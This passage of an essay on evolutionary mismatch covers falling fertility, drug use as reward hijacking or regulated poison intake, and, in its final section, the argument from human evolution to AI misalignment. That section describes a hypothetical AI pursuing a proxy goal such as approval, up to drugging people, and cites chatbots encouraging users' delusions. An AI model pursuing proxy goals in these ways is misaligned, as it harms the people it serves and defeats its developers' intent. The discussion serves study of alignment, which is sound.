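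Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder suggest closer attention to why people postpone having children. Someone who delays for an education, a career or a better partner may end up childless, and childlessness cannot be a way of investing more in each child. In the United States, births are falling among women in their twenties and rising among women over 30, as postponement would predict.

Evidence from Basel also gives the trade-off little support. Jaeggi and colleagues examined 13,663 birth records from 1896 to 1939, when fertility was falling quickly. They expected mothers who had already borne many children, and their newborns, to be in worse condition, but found almost no sign of this. Better-off women had fewer children, although they could presumably have afforded more. But the records end at birth, so the team could not detect later disadvantages, such as less schooling.

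Imitation could explain how small families spread beyond the people who first had reasons to want them. A mother passes her values to a few children, while a teacher who stayed childless to pursue a career may influence hundreds. Colleran describes a model by Jeremy Kendal and colleagues in which a preference for small families spreads even against strong natural selection, if people learn a lot from their peers and feel little pressure to conform to the old norm. This fits the way fertility decline often reaches poorer regions through a shared language or religion, and the fact that the culturally isolated Old Order Anabaptists in the United States still have large families.

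But most of these models assume that high-status people have fewer children, so they explain the spread of low fertility better than its origin. Imitation is also hard to distinguish from a response to the same incentives. If a couple has two children after their successful neighbors did, they may have copied them or responded to the same school fees.

### Fourteen thousand Swedes and their descendants

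Two of the hypotheses in the table imply that small families eventually leave more descendants. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested this with records of about 14,000 people born at a hospital in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929. They knew how many children these people's parents had, and followed the descendants through national registers until 2009.

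Small families clearly helped children get ahead. After adjustment for the parents' social position and other differences, people from families of one or two children had school marks 0.33 standard deviations higher than people from families of seven or more. That would put the average child from a small family above about 63 percent of children from the largest ones. People from small families also had family incomes 0.21 standard deviations higher in adulthood, and the gap in university entry was equivalent to 0.96 standard deviations. Small families helped most when the parents had high status, perhaps because those parents could pay for advantages that the state did not provide to everyone.

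The unadjusted figures show how the original parents' family size was related to education and reproduction in later generations.

| | Original parents had 1–2 children | Original parents had 7 or more |
|---|---|---|
| **Entered university** | | |
| Children | 14.8% | 4.0% |
| Grandchildren | 37.0% | 27.9% |
| Great-grandchildren | 41.4% | 37.8% |
| **Average number of children** | | |
| Children | 1.65 | 1.65 |
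| Grandchildren | 1.78 | 1.86 |
| Great-grandchildren, by 2009 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

Children from small families had no more children of their own than children from large families, and their descendants had slightly fewer. The last row is less reliable because many great-grandchildren were still young in 2009, and families that reproduced earlier had a head start. If each had 1.65 children, two siblings would give their parents 3.3 grandchildren, while seven would give them about 11.6.

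Goodman and colleagues also estimated the long-term fitness of each person born between 1915 and 1929. They calculated how many more children each living descendant could expect to have (*v*), given the descendant's age, sex and existing children. They multiplied this by the share of genes inherited from the original person (*r*), which is one-half for a child and one-quarter for a grandchild, and added up the results:

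*F* = Σ *rᵢvᵢ*.

Fitness rose almost in a straight line with the number of children, across the whole range. If small families were adaptive, it should have peaked at some moderate number. These Swedes averaged 1.7 children, far below the number that would have maximized their fitness.

Couples were not randomly assigned a family size, so parents of seven may have been healthier or fonder of family life. If they passed these traits on to their children, this would hide some of the harm of growing up in a crowded home. But for two children to leave as many descendants as seven, crowding would have to cut each child's reproduction by about 71 percent, and the inherited advantages are very unlikely to be large enough to hide a reduction of that size. Sweden's generous welfare state may have made growing up in a large family less of a disadvantage than it is elsewhere, although shorter studies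 in other rich countries reached similar results.

### Rich men and rich women

The sociologist Rosemary Hopcroft found that richer American men still have more biological children, while women who earn more have fewer. The Institute for Family Studies' *The more things change* reports that the pattern holds at ages 45 to 65 and among parents, so childlessness does not fully explain it. The Washington Examiner's *Money can’t buy women love* reports that Hopcroft first used data from 2014 and found the same pattern in data from 2021.

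Marriage probably accounts for part of the difference between men and women. Income explained about 2.5 percent of the variation in whether American men born between 1890 and 1910 ever married, but around 20 percent for men born in 1973, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *More babies for the rich*. If women prefer husbands with good incomes, richer men have more chances to become fathers. Fathers may also work longer hours to support their children, so higher income is not necessarily why they became fathers.

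The Swedish data fit this pattern for one generation. Sons of the highest-status parents had 1.92 children on average, compared with 1.52 for sons of unskilled manual workers, while daughters differed little (1.78 and 1.73). By the next generation, the difference had disappeared.

Hopcroft's finding is good evidence against the claim that seeking status has become useless for reproduction, at least for men, but it does not show that small families are adaptive. A rich man with three children may leave more descendants than a poor man with one, but he would probably leave even more if he had six.

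### Strategic for parents without being adaptive

Parents who want their children to go to university and earn well can reasonably have fewer children. Goodman and colleagues accept that small families are strategic in this sense, but the small families in their study did not leave more descendants than the large ones, so having a small family was not adaptive. Behavioral ecologists were right that people adjust family size to the costs of raising children, but the adjustment no longer maximizes fitness.

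Very low fertility also meets the definition of a fitness mismatch in absolute terms. Human numbers grew slowly for most of prehistory, so the average woman must have had only slightly more than two children who grew up. The average woman in the European Union has 1.34 births, which is fewer than that even if every child survives. The lost fitness is clear, but researchers still disagree about which evolved trait is responsible. It could be the desire for sex, the pursuit of status, concern for children's success or the habit of copying successful people, and several may be involved.

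### A longer horizon, rare disasters and renewed selection

In Sweden, the advantage of descendants of small families shrank before it brought any reproductive benefit. Their lead in university entry fell from about 11 percentage points among children to 4 among great-grandchildren. Someone who thinks small families are adaptive can reply that four generations is too short a test, because a well-off family might turn its advantages into more descendants later. But even if the descendants of a couple with two children each had 10 percent more children than the descendants of a couple with four, they would need more than seven generations, or about 200 years, to catch up. The Swedish descendants of small families showed no such fertility advantage.

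Another defense appeals to rare disasters, in which wealthy families might survive while poorer ones die. If large families leave 30 percent more descendants per generation than small ones, and a disaster strikes every ten generations, the large families' lineages will have grown almost 14-fold relative to the others by the time it strikes (1.3 to the tenth power). The disaster would have to kill about 93 percent of their members, and nobody from the small families, just to cancel that growth. Colleran reports that modelers have found it extremely difficult to create conditions in which disasters give small families the long-run advantage. The Swedish records cover too short a period to rule out this defense, but a defender would need evidence that disasters were frequent and selective enough.

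Selection may also now favor people who want children. If they pass this desire on, through genes or upbringing, their descendants should make up a larger share of each new generation, and birth rates should eventually recover. This prediction implies that low fertility is maladaptive now, because otherwise selection would not be removing it.

Whether it happens depends on how closely children take after their parents. Imagine a religious group that makes up 1 percent of a population. Its women have four surviving children each, while other women have 1.6. If all the children stay in the group, it will make up about half the population after five generations. If three in ten leave in each generation and adopt the majority's habits, the group's share will approach half but never reach it.

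Colleran describes a more detailed model by Martin Kolk and colleagues in which large families inevitably take over if children closely follow their parents' preferences. Small families can persist if people often depart from those preferences and new ways of life that favor few children keep appearing. In the Swedish study, the original parents' family size explained only about 0.1 percent of the variation in how many children their children and grandchildren had. With such weak inheritance, selection would raise birth rates very slowly, and a new reason to have fewer children could easily cancel the gain.

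## Drug use as hijacked reward or ancient exposure

Drug abuse is a standard example of mismatch because many researchers think drugs bypass the purpose of reward. In this view, drugs make users feel that they have gained something useful when they have gained nothing, much as contraception lets people enjoy sex without having children. A group of anthropologists disagrees, pointing out that most popular drugs are plant poisons, which animals have been eating for hundreds of millions of years. They suggest that people evolved to take small amounts on purpose.

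### A false signal of success

Randolph Nesse and the neuroscientist Kent Berridge set out the mismatch explanation in 1997, in *Psychoactive drug use in evolutionary perspective*. They argued that pure drugs, and direct ways of taking them such as injection, are evolutionarily new. An animal normally has to find food or a mate before it feels rewarded, but a drug acts directly on the brain mechanisms behind the feeling, falsely signaling a fitness benefit. They also distinguished liking, the pleasure a drug gives, from wanting, the urge to get more. Wanting can continue after liking has gone, which would explain why some people keep taking a drug they no longer enjoy.

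Most accounts of the mechanism center on dopamine, which neurons in the midbrain release into a region called the nucleus accumbens. Sullivan, Hagen and Hammerstein (2008), in *Revealing the paradox of drug reward in human evolution*, describe one influential view of what these neurons do. They fire more when a reward is better than expected, don't respond to a reward the animal fully expected, and fire less when an expected reward fails to arrive. If *R* is the reward and *V* is what the animal expected, the dopamine signal is the error

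*δ* = *R* − *V*.

After each experience, the expectation, *V*, moves part of the way toward the reward. If food is worth 10 and *V* moves a fifth of the way each time, it climbs from 0 to 2, then to 3.6, and levels off near 10. The error is then close to zero and learning stops.

Drugs raise dopamine by other routes. Cocaine stops neurons from reabsorbing the dopamine they release. Opioids inhibit the cells that normally inhibit dopamine neurons, and nicotine seems to excite dopamine neurons both directly and indirectly. In 2004 the neuroscientist David Redish modeled these effects by assuming that a drug always adds a surge, *D*, that no expectation can cancel, so the error never falls below *D*. If *D* is 2, the expected value of the drug rises by at least 0.4 with every dose and eventually exceeds that of any food.

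This simple version of the hijack hypothesis is probably wrong. When an animal already knows that one signal predicts food, it learns little about a second signal that appears alongside the first, because the food is no longer a surprise. If cocaine were always a surprise, rats should still learn about a second signal for it. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this in 2007 and found that the rats did not. Hagen, Roulette and Sullivan (2013) add in *Explaining Human Recreational Use of 'pesticides'* that most laboratory animals prefer sweetened water or company to a drug when they have the choice.

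A drug can still do great damage without being irresistible. According to Stanford University (2025), long use makes it harder to feel pleasure from anything, and people take more just to feel normal. The idea of hijacking also remains popular. *The Pleistocene transition to meat eating and the evolution of "recreational" drug use* (Hagen, 2025) quotes Nora Volkow, the longtime director of the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, using the word in 2025.

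### Why people seek out plant poisons

Nicotine, cocaine and morphine evolved because they deterred animals from eating the plants that contain them. The evidence is clearest for tobacco, where plants engineered to make less nicotine lost about three times as much leaf area to animals as normal plants did. Making these defenses can also reduce reproduction. When no animals attacked, tobacco plants treated with a substance that boosts nicotine and other defenses produced 26 percent fewer seeds than untreated plants. Selection would probably not have maintained chemicals that reduce seed production if they had also attracted animals.

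Animals evolved defenses in turn, including bitter taste, nausea and the cytochrome P450s, a large family of liver enzymes that break down poisons. Sullivan and colleagues describe a "paradox of drug reward", in which people seek out chemicals that evolved in plants to deter consumption and that the human body recognizes as toxic.

They use the enzymes to argue that humans have always been exposed to such chemicals. Without that exposure, random mutations should have degraded the genes for these enzymes. But in a survey of 11 of the genes in 93 people, DNA differences that alter the enzyme were only 27 percent as common as those that leave it unchanged, after accounting for how many of each kind are possible. This indicates that selection has been removing most damaging mutations. Extra working copies of one gene, *CYP2D6*, are also unusually common in Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Its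 enzyme breaks down opioids and amphetamine-like compounds. People in Ethiopia and Arabia chew khat, which contains amphetamine-like compounds, and the opium poppy is native to the region around Turkey.

These findings count strongly against a poison-free past, but we can infer little from them about any particular drug, because each enzyme handles many chemicals. Even Hagen and colleagues describe human exposure to nicotine as evolutionarily novel. More importantly, long exposure to a substance can produce a defense against it without producing an appetite for it. Nor does long exposure imply benefit, since snakes have been biting primates for millions of years and their venom is still harmful.

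A poison could also deter most animals but happen to stimulate reward in some. Sullivan and colleagues accept this possibility but reply that first-time smokers usually feel sick rather than pleased. They are right that a false signal of pleasure poorly explains the first few cigarettes. But many teenagers start because their friends smoke, and nicotine could hijack their reward system once they have had enough of it to want more.

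### Keeping the dose small

The anthropologists' alternative, the neurotoxin regulation hypothesis, is that the brain evolved to control the intake of plant poisons so that the benefits exceed the harms. Hagen and colleagues compare this to the appetite for salt. People like salty food without knowing that sodium helps keep body fluids in balance, and they stop well short of a dangerous amount.

When the nicotine content of their cigarettes changes, smokers adjust how they smoke, which keeps the nicotine concentration in their blood fairly constant. Hagen and colleagues also argue that fatal overdoses would be common if nicotine were purely rewarding. They put the lethal dose for an adult at 30 to 60 milligrams, while a smoker absorbs 0.5 to 2 milligrams from a cigarette.

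The argument about overdoses is weak. The body removes half of its nicotine in about two hours, so someone who absorbs 1 milligram every hour never has more than

1 / (1 − 2^(−1/2)) ≈ 3.4 milligrams

in the body, however long they continue. The usual figure for the lethal dose is probably also far too low. In 2014 the toxicologist Bernd Mayer traced it to doubtful self-experiments in the nineteenth century and estimated that a fatal dose is more than 500 milligrams. Cigarettes deliver nicotine too slowly to kill in this way, whether or not the brain is controlling the dose.

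Smokers' adjustments to weaker or stronger cigarettes are better evidence that they regulate their nicotine intake. But they would make the same adjustments if they smoked more when withdrawal made them uncomfortable and less when they began to feel sick. To show that people evolved to want a little nicotine, researchers need evidence that small amounts were once useful.

### Why children and many women avoid drugs

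Nicotine disrupts the developing brain, so the regulation hypothesis predicts that children will avoid it, and that women of childbearing age will too, though less strongly. Children clearly do avoid it. In a survey of 85,052 drug users in many countries, almost none had started before the age of 10, and use rose quickly from about 12. Blood tests of 5,932 American children aged 3 to 10, of whom 1,111 lived with a smoker, found none with a level of nicotine byproducts that clearly indicated smoking.

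On a simple hijack model, anyone who enjoys sugar should also enjoy drugs. Many neuroscientists attribute teenage drug use to a reward system that matures before the frontal regions that restrain it, but this does not explain why younger children abstain. Laws and parents could explain why they avoid tobacco. Coffee is more informative, because American children drink very little of it although no law prevents them. Parents may still discourage it, but children probably just dislike the taste.

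The evidence on women is harder to interpret. Hagen and Tushingham (2019), in *The Prehistory of Psychoactive Drug Use*, report that about 32 percent of men smoke in developing countries and 30 percent in developed ones, compared with 3.1 and 17.2 percent of women. They connect the difference among women to birth rates, since women with many children spend much of their adult lives pregnant or breastfeeding. An earlier analysis by Hagen and two colleagues found that women smoked less in high-fertility countries even after adjustment for income and gender inequality.

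Hagen's 2025 talk includes data on 3.7 million people in 67 low- and middle-income countries. Pregnant women had 16 percent lower odds of using tobacco, and breastfeeding women 12 percent lower odds. (The odds are the number of users divided by the number of nonusers.) These differences go in the predicted direction, but they are far smaller than the gap between the sexes. The smoking rates above imply that women's odds of smoking in developing countries are about one-fifteenth of men's. Marriage was associated with lower odds of tobacco use in women and higher odds in men, which suggests that social expectations matter a great deal.

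A defender can reply that women evolved to be cautious throughout their fertile years, not only during pregnancy. Some biological evidence supports this. Women break down nicotine faster than men until menopause, and faster still when pregnant. But customs and birth rates have changed together in rich countries, so the rise in smoking among women there fits either explanation.

All this evidence concerns avoidance. A child who hates bitter tastes will refuse coffee and cigarettes whether or not either ever benefited adults. So a hijack model that includes ordinary defenses against poison makes much the same predictions about age and sex as the regulation hypothesis.

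### Worms and tobacco among the Aka

The main benefit that Hagen and colleagues propose is protection from parasites. Nicotine and arecoline, the drug in betel nut, attack the nervous systems of worms, and farmers have used both to deworm animals. Tobacco hornworms, which are caterpillars, show how a poison can help the animal that eats it. Nicotine makes healthy caterpillars convert food less efficiently, but it protects them from a wasp whose young develop inside them. If a poison costs every user *c* in fitness and gives infected users a benefit *b*, and a proportion *p* of the population is infected, using it pays on average when

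*pb* > *c*.

Among people who nearly all have worms, even a modest benefit could be enough. Where hardly anyone has them, only the cost remains.

In a 2014 study, Casey Roulette and colleagues tested the idea among the Aka, foragers in the Central African Republic. The Aka have many worms and almost no access to deworming drugs, though they are not relics of the Pleistocene. The team measured cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, in saliva from 206 men and counted worm eggs in their stool. Men with more cotinine had fewer worms. The team also gave some men the deworming drug albendazole and others a placebo. Two weeks later, the treated men had lower cotinine than the placebo group, as expected if people smoke partly in response to infection. Roulette's dissertation, *Behavioral Ecology of Tobacco and Cannabis Use Among Aka Foragers* (2015), adds that men with more cotinine in the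 first year had less reinfection by the second.

The correlation alone is weak support for the hypothesis, because the hypothesis could explain either a negative or a positive correlation. If nicotine kills worms, heavy smokers should have fewer of them, but if worms make people smoke, heavily infected men should smoke more. Men who could afford more tobacco may also have been healthier for other reasons.

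The experiment is more informative because the team assigned the treatment at random, but its result looks fragile. In undated slides from an early analysis of 191 men (Hagen, Roulette and colleagues' *Drugs are bad...for pathogens*), cotinine rose by an average of 16 percent in the placebo group and 4 percent in the treated group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.17). The overall distributions of the changes did differ (*p* = 0.019), and an effect on the average depended on the men's age or cannabis use. Hagen, Roulette and colleagues also acknowledge that removing worms might change how the body processes nicotine, in which case cotinine could fall without anyone smoking less. A larger trial that measured cotinine and counted cigarettes would help.

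A companion study, *High prevalence of cannabis use among Aka foragers of the Congo Basin* (2016), also found fewer worms and less reinfection among cannabis users. But Roulette and Hewlett (2018), in *Patterns of Cannabis Use among Congo Basin Hunter-Gatherers*, report that people in the region have used cannabis for less than two centuries, and tobacco came from the Americas. The Aka therefore cannot have evolved an appetite for either plant in particular. Hagen and colleagues accept this and propose a more general mechanism that detects poisons affecting the nervous system.

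According to Washington State University's *Medical marijuana*, the Aka drink a tea made from a local plant, *motunga*, to fight worms, but they don't regard tobacco or cannabis as medicine. Any self-medication with those drugs would therefore have to be unconscious. No one has directly shown that smoking kills worms in people.

In the newest version of the hypothesis, Hagen argues that human ancestors needed more medicinal plants after they began eating a lot of meat, because wild animals carry diseases. A review of infections linked to wild meat found 60 pathogens, of which 37 percent were parasitic worms. Most of the rest were bacteria, viruses and single-celled parasites, which have no nervous system for plant toxins to poison. Some plant toxins harm these pathogens in other ways, but protection against them would not explain why people seek out drugs that affect the brain.

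### Alcohol in fallen fruit

Alcohol is a separate case because it comes from yeast rather than from a plant's defenses. Yeasts produce ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, as they feed on the sugar in ripe fruit. The biologist Robert Dudley proposed in his "drunken monkey" hypothesis that ancestral primates evolved an attraction to ethanol because its smell led them to ripe fruit and its presence indicated calories.

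The enzyme ADH4, one of the first to come into contact with alcohol in the digestive tract, provides genetic evidence of ancient exposure. In 2015 Matthew Carrigan and colleagues compared the enzyme in 18 primate species and reconstructed nine ancestral versions in the laboratory. In most primates it barely works on ethanol. *The Promise of an Evolutionary Perspective of Alcohol Consumption* (2023) reports that these versions work well on chemicals such as geraniol, which deter animals from eating leaves. About 10 million years ago, in the common ancestor of humans, chimpanzees and gorillas, a single amino acid change made the enzyme 40 times better at breaking down ethanol, according to *Alcohol discrimination and preferences in two species of nectar-feeding primate* (2016). The same change arose separately in the aye-aye, a lemur that prefers stronger alcohol.

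Carrigan's team suggested that these ancestors had begun to spend more time on the ground, where they ate fallen, fermenting fruit. *Tools to tipple* (2015) reports that the anthropologist Katharine Milton had objected that wild primates rarely eat overripe fruit. But *Fermented fruits* (Dominy, Fannin and colleagues, 2025) points to growing evidence that fermented fruit matters in the diets of African apes, which eat fruit from the ground.

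*Ethanol ingestion via frugivory in wild chimpanzees* (2025) reports the ethanol content of 20 kinds of fruit that chimpanzees eat at two sites. The fruit averaged 0.31 percent ethanol by weight at one site and 0.32 percent at the other. A chimpanzee that ate 4.5 kilograms of such fruit in a day would take in about 14 grams of ethanol, the amount in a standard American drink.

These results make long exposure to alcohol very likely. They give less support to an evolved attraction to it, because chimpanzees indifferent to ethanol would still swallow it along with the sugar, and a better enzyme could have evolved just because it made the fruit less toxic. *Human Evolution and Dietary Ethanol* (2021) notes that fruit flies live longer with a little ethanol than with none, but that nobody has evaluated how regular drinking affects human reproductive fitness.

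A chimpanzee has to eat fruit for most of the day to get one drink's worth of ethanol, and its stomach limits how much more it can take in. A person can get the same amount from a shot of whiskey in a few seconds. Farming made alcohol easier to get long before anyone distilled it, and there are signs of a genetic response. A variant of another alcohol gene, *ADH1B*, lowers the risk of alcoholism, and it spread in East Asia around the time people began to grow rice. *Signatures of Convergent Evolution and Natural Selection at the Alcohol Dehydrogenase Gene Region* (2022) found strong selection near the same genes in several Ethiopian farming populations, but not in similar hunter-gatherers nearby. If drinking caused this selection, alcohol had become harmful enough to affect how many descendants people left. Hagen and Tushingham caution that the *ADH1B* enzyme also acts on other substances,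 so the selection may have had nothing to do with alcohol.

### Traces of early drug use

Claims about the earliest human drug use are doubtful. Excavators at Shanidar Cave in Iraq found pollen from medicinal plants, including the stimulant ephedra, around a Neanderthal buried about 60,000 years ago. Some archaeologists concluded that the man had been a shaman, but burrowing rodents may have carried in the flowers. Others have interpreted the geometric patterns in Paleolithic cave art as drug visions, although fasting and repetitive drumming can also alter consciousness.

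Firmer evidence begins near the end of the last ice age. In 2024 Jacob Morales and colleagues reported ephedra remains about 15,000 years old from a burial area at Taforalt in Morocco, though the plant's fleshy cones are also edible. In 2022 Daron Duke and colleagues described charred tobacco seeds about 12,300 years old from a hearth in Utah. Tobacco is poor food and poor fuel, so people probably used it as a drug, but researchers cannot tell from the seeds whether they chewed or smoked it. The earliest evidence of controlled fermentation, from China and the Middle East, is between 9,000 and 13,000 years old.

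Leaves decay, so people may have chewed drug plants much earlier without leaving a trace. The Utah hearth is only about 490 generations old, too recent for a complex new mechanism to have evolved since. The regulation hypothesis therefore depends on much older exposure to other plants, and the evidence for that exposure comes from enzymes and taste receptors, not archaeology.

### Purity, speed and synthetic opioids

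Supporters of the hijack model can accept ancient exposure but argue that modern doses and methods are new. *Classical and novel psychoactive substances* (2013) argues that distillation and purification have outpaced evolved defenses. Dried coca leaves, for example, contain roughly half a percent cocaine, so someone would have to chew about 20 grams to take in 100 milligrams. Unlike powder, the leaves limit the dose because they are bulky and their cocaine is absorbed slowly.

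Sullivan and colleagues answer that wild tobaccos generally contain more nicotine than commercial ones, and that traditional users of some drug plants knew how to free the drug chemically so that it passed quickly through the lining of the mouth. Their reply holds for tobacco and betel nut, but not for modern opioids. Chemists first made fentanyl around 1960, and about 2 milligrams can kill. Bitter taste and nausea can hardly limit a dose that a user injects or inhales within seconds. In 2022, overdoses involving synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, killed nearly 74,000 Americans.

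Sullivan and colleagues concede that heroin use may be a mismatch, but they think it is a poor basis for a general theory of drug use. In a 2004 American survey, only 0.2 percent of people had used heroin in the past year, compared with 34 percent for tobacco. This is a fair objection to explaining all drug use by heroin, but a drug that few people use can still kill many of them, and one model doesn't have to cover every drug.

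| Drug | Nearest ancient exposure | What is new | Explanation that fits better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, tea, khat, betel nut | Bitter plants in the diet | Constant supply | Regulation of the dose, though an ancient benefit is unproven |
| Cigarettes | Other plant poisons | Many small, fast doses a day for decades | Regulation for the amount, hijack for the addiction |
| Beer and wine | Fermenting fruit | Strength and supply | Old exposure at a new dose |
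| Spirits | Fermenting fruit | Much greater strength | Hijack |
| Cocaine powder and crack | Chewed leaves | Purity and speed | Hijack |
| Heroin and fentanyl | Opium poppies at most | Purity, speed and extreme potency | Hijack |

The mismatch remains even if the regulation hypothesis is right. Sullivan and colleagues say that in rich countries, where people live long and have few parasites, the harm of tobacco now outweighs any protection against worms. Smoking there would be an evolved appetite that has lost its benefit, like the taste for sugar. Sullivan and Hagen (2002), in *Psychotropic substance-seeking*, had already concluded that researchers should extend the idea of mismatch to cover ancient exposure rather than abandon it.

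The two explanations still differ about the past. If smoking is self-medication, heavier smokers should be healthier or have more surviving children than lighter smokers where worms are common, at least up to some dose. They should do no better if drugs only ever hijacked reward. Comparing smokers with nonsmokers would be difficult among the Aka, since 95 percent of the men smoke, but researchers could compare men who smoke different amounts and follow their families for a generation.

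## The argument from human misalignment to AI

Some AI safety researchers treat sweeteners and contraception as a warning about alignment, meaning whether an AI's goals match the ones its developers intended. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the best-known version of the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers train an AI by repeatedly adjusting it toward behavior they reward. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this need not produce an AI that wants what its developers want, just as natural selection did not produce people who want to spread their genes.

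### The argument step by step

Kaj Sotala, who criticizes the argument in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), reduces it to two premises and a conclusion. Evolution optimized humans for inclusive fitness, humans did not end up aiming at fitness, and so an AI optimized for some goal may not aim at that goal. A longer version separates the claims that different critics dispute:

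1. Natural selection favored traits that raised inclusive fitness.
2. The people it produced want other things, such as sweetness, sex and status, rather than fitness itself.
3. With modern technology, people get those things in ways that no longer serve fitness.
4. Training resembles selection, because it rewards what a system does without directly setting what the system wants.
5. An AI trained on an objective therefore need not want that objective, even if it behaves well in training.
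6. A powerful AI of this kind would depart so far from the objective that the result would be disastrous.

Soares draws a similar distinction in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). He hopes nobody disputes the claim about what people want, but expects more disagreement about how badly things would go if an AI valued goodness only as much as people value fitness.

AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes the book's analogy between human evolution and AI training. Selection made people like sweetness rather than want calories, and once they controlled their surroundings they invented sucralose, which is sweet but provides no energy. Developers likewise cannot directly make an AI want to help people, so they train it on outward signs such as human approval. A more powerful AI might discover that drugging people wins the most approval. Or it might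 have developed a stranger preference in training, as far from human welfare as sucralose is from food.

The general criticisms of mismatch explanations affect different steps of this argument.

| Criticism | Step it reaches | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can reconstruct ancestral minds | 1 | Small, because people can examine their present desires without knowing the history of each one |
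| Humans had no single ancestral environment | 1 | Makes "what selection favored" harder to state |
| Behavior is flexible and often still adaptive | 3 | Removes some examples |
| People build surroundings that suit them | 3 and 6 | Suggests that pursuing other goals can still serve fitness |
| Human genes have kept changing | 3 | Suggests that a divergence may eventually shrink, though not within a few generations |

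None of them applies to step 2, which is about what people want. Step 4 depends on how similar training is to evolution, which is a separate dispute.

### Sweet food, drugs and contraception

In the Clearer Thinking interview *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares gives Oreos and Doritos as further examples. Such food does make people eat more, but sugar may not always have been scarce, and most of the resulting disease occurs after people have had children. Junk food is therefore good evidence of harm to health but weak evidence of reduced reproductive fitness.

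By contrast, the popularity of sucralose, which is roughly 600 times as sweet as sugar, is clear evidence that people want the taste for its own sake. But sucralose is a poor example of harm, because someone who already eats too much may well be better off with a diet drink than a sugary one. In that case, the sweetener doesn't cause a mismatch.

Fentanyl and heroin fit the idea of a false reward more clearly than tobacco and alcohol, which have a longer and more disputed history. Addiction is also an imperfect model for the AI argument, which concerns a capable agent pursuing the wrong goal. Many addicts want to stop and can't, so their behavior departs from their own goals as well as from fitness. This makes it weaker evidence of what a capable agent would do with more power.

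Contraception is the strongest of the usual examples, because people use it deliberately and it directly reduces how many children they have. Sotala objects that contraception did not suddenly break the link between sex and descendants. Foragers already limited family size by infanticide or neglect, and people have always weighed having children against other things. In a 2022 survey Sotala cites, 78 percent of respondents had children or wanted them.

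Infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception, however, because the mother has already gone through the strain and danger of pregnancy. More importantly, the same way of weighing children against other goals can have a different result in a new environment. A forager who spaced births widely may have raised more surviving children, whereas the Swedes in the Uppsala records lost long-term fitness by having small families. Sotala may be right that people still make the same kind of decision, but a mismatch explanation would predict that.

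Sperm donation is an even clearer example because it takes so little effort. In a few hours at a clinic, a man with two children could donate enough sperm to father 20 more, giving him 11 times as many children as before. Soares says that if people cared mainly about reproduction, they would compete for places at sperm and egg banks as hard as they compete for places at universities. Clinics could not accept everyone, but few men apply. But in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a written debate with a pseudonymous critic, Jacob Cannell mentions men who go to great lengths to donate sperm, including some who have committed felonies to do it.

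### Wanting fitness and serving it

Soares's argument is about motives. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Thou Art Godshatter* points out that nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century. Even if people could not have wanted something they had no concept of, they did have the concept of a grandchild, and selection could have made them want as many grandchildren as possible above everything else. Instead, it gave them a mixture of desires in which children compete with comfort, curiosity and status.

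Soares supports the claim about motives with thought experiments. In one, someone offers to replace a person's enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that contributes to fitness in the same way but more effectively, and to make whatever other changes are needed to keep the person equally attractive to mates. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept, but most people would be horrified. In another, a couple's children could move into silicon bodies and leave their genes behind. Most parents would still love them, although nearly everything of value by the standard of genetic fitness would be gone.

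Answers to such questions are imperfect evidence. A person who readily agreed to let strangers alter their brain might soon come to harm, so refusing could increase fitness. People may also be wrong about their own motives. The rarity of sperm donation is more convincing because it reflects what people do when they have a real opportunity.

Some of the disagreement is about what "maximizer" means. *Deprecated: Some humans are fitness maximizers*, a reply to Soares that its author later withdrew, defined a maximizer as an agent making its best attempt, even if that attempt is mediocre and relies on proxies. By that definition, people might count as fitness maximizers, but so might a mayfly that lays its eggs on a solar panel. A definition that broad cannot help predict what an agent will do in new conditions.

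This is close to Symons's distinction between adaptive behavior and adaptations. Kipsigis brides, for example, may maximize their number of children without trying to. Even if every modern habit were adaptive, the second step of the AI argument would still hold.

Soares uses the same distinction to argue that good behavior in training is weak evidence of good motives. In the interview with Clearer Thinking, he compares the theory that ancestral humans cared about reproduction with the theory that they cared about things that happened to lead to it. Both theories predict that smarter humans would leave more descendants, so an observer who saw this could not tell the theories apart. Only later events, such as the invention of birth control, would show which was true.

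Soares concludes that the helpfulness of current AI systems is not evidence either way. This is strictly true only if both theories predict helpfulness equally strongly. For example, if an AI with the intended goal would behave well in training with probability 0.99, and an AI with a substitute goal with probability 0.90, good behavior multiplies the odds of the intended goal by 0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1, which is very weak evidence for it. Soares therefore looks for cases where the two theories make different predictions. He cites chatbots that encouraged delusions in some users, even though the same chatbots, when asked what to do about such a person, recommended telling the person to get some sleep.

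Evidence that modern behavior is adaptive matters much more for the last step of the argument, the claim that the divergence must be large or ruinous. If people who pursue food, status and affection usually serve fitness anyway, even in cities, then an AI with slightly wrong goals might usually serve its makers. Laland and Brown and the behavioral ecologists therefore weaken this claim.

Soares replies that similar goals lead to different actions when pursued to extremes. A forager who picks the sweetest wild fruit will eat well, but a chemist who can make any molecule and looks for the sweetest will find one with no food value. Similarly, love for one's children and concern for one's genes lead to nearly the same actions until someone offers to separate the child from the genome. The more options an agent has, the more likely it is to find one where its goal and the intended goal conflict.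 The point is sound, but we can't infer from it how bad the conflicts would be.

### Did evolution select for fitness?

Sotala thinks the first step is technically incorrect. Selection acts on particular traits, and fitness measures how strongly it favors them. In Sotala's example, a breeder who likes pale moths has 100 moths with two versions of a color gene. The breeder lets all 36 pale moths reproduce, along with three-quarters of the 48 intermediate ones and half of the 16 dark ones. The frequency of the pale version rises from 60 to 67.5 percent. Sotala calculates a fitness of 45 for the pale version and 32.5 for the dark version. But the breeder was selecting for paleness, and it would be odd to say they were selecting for fitness.

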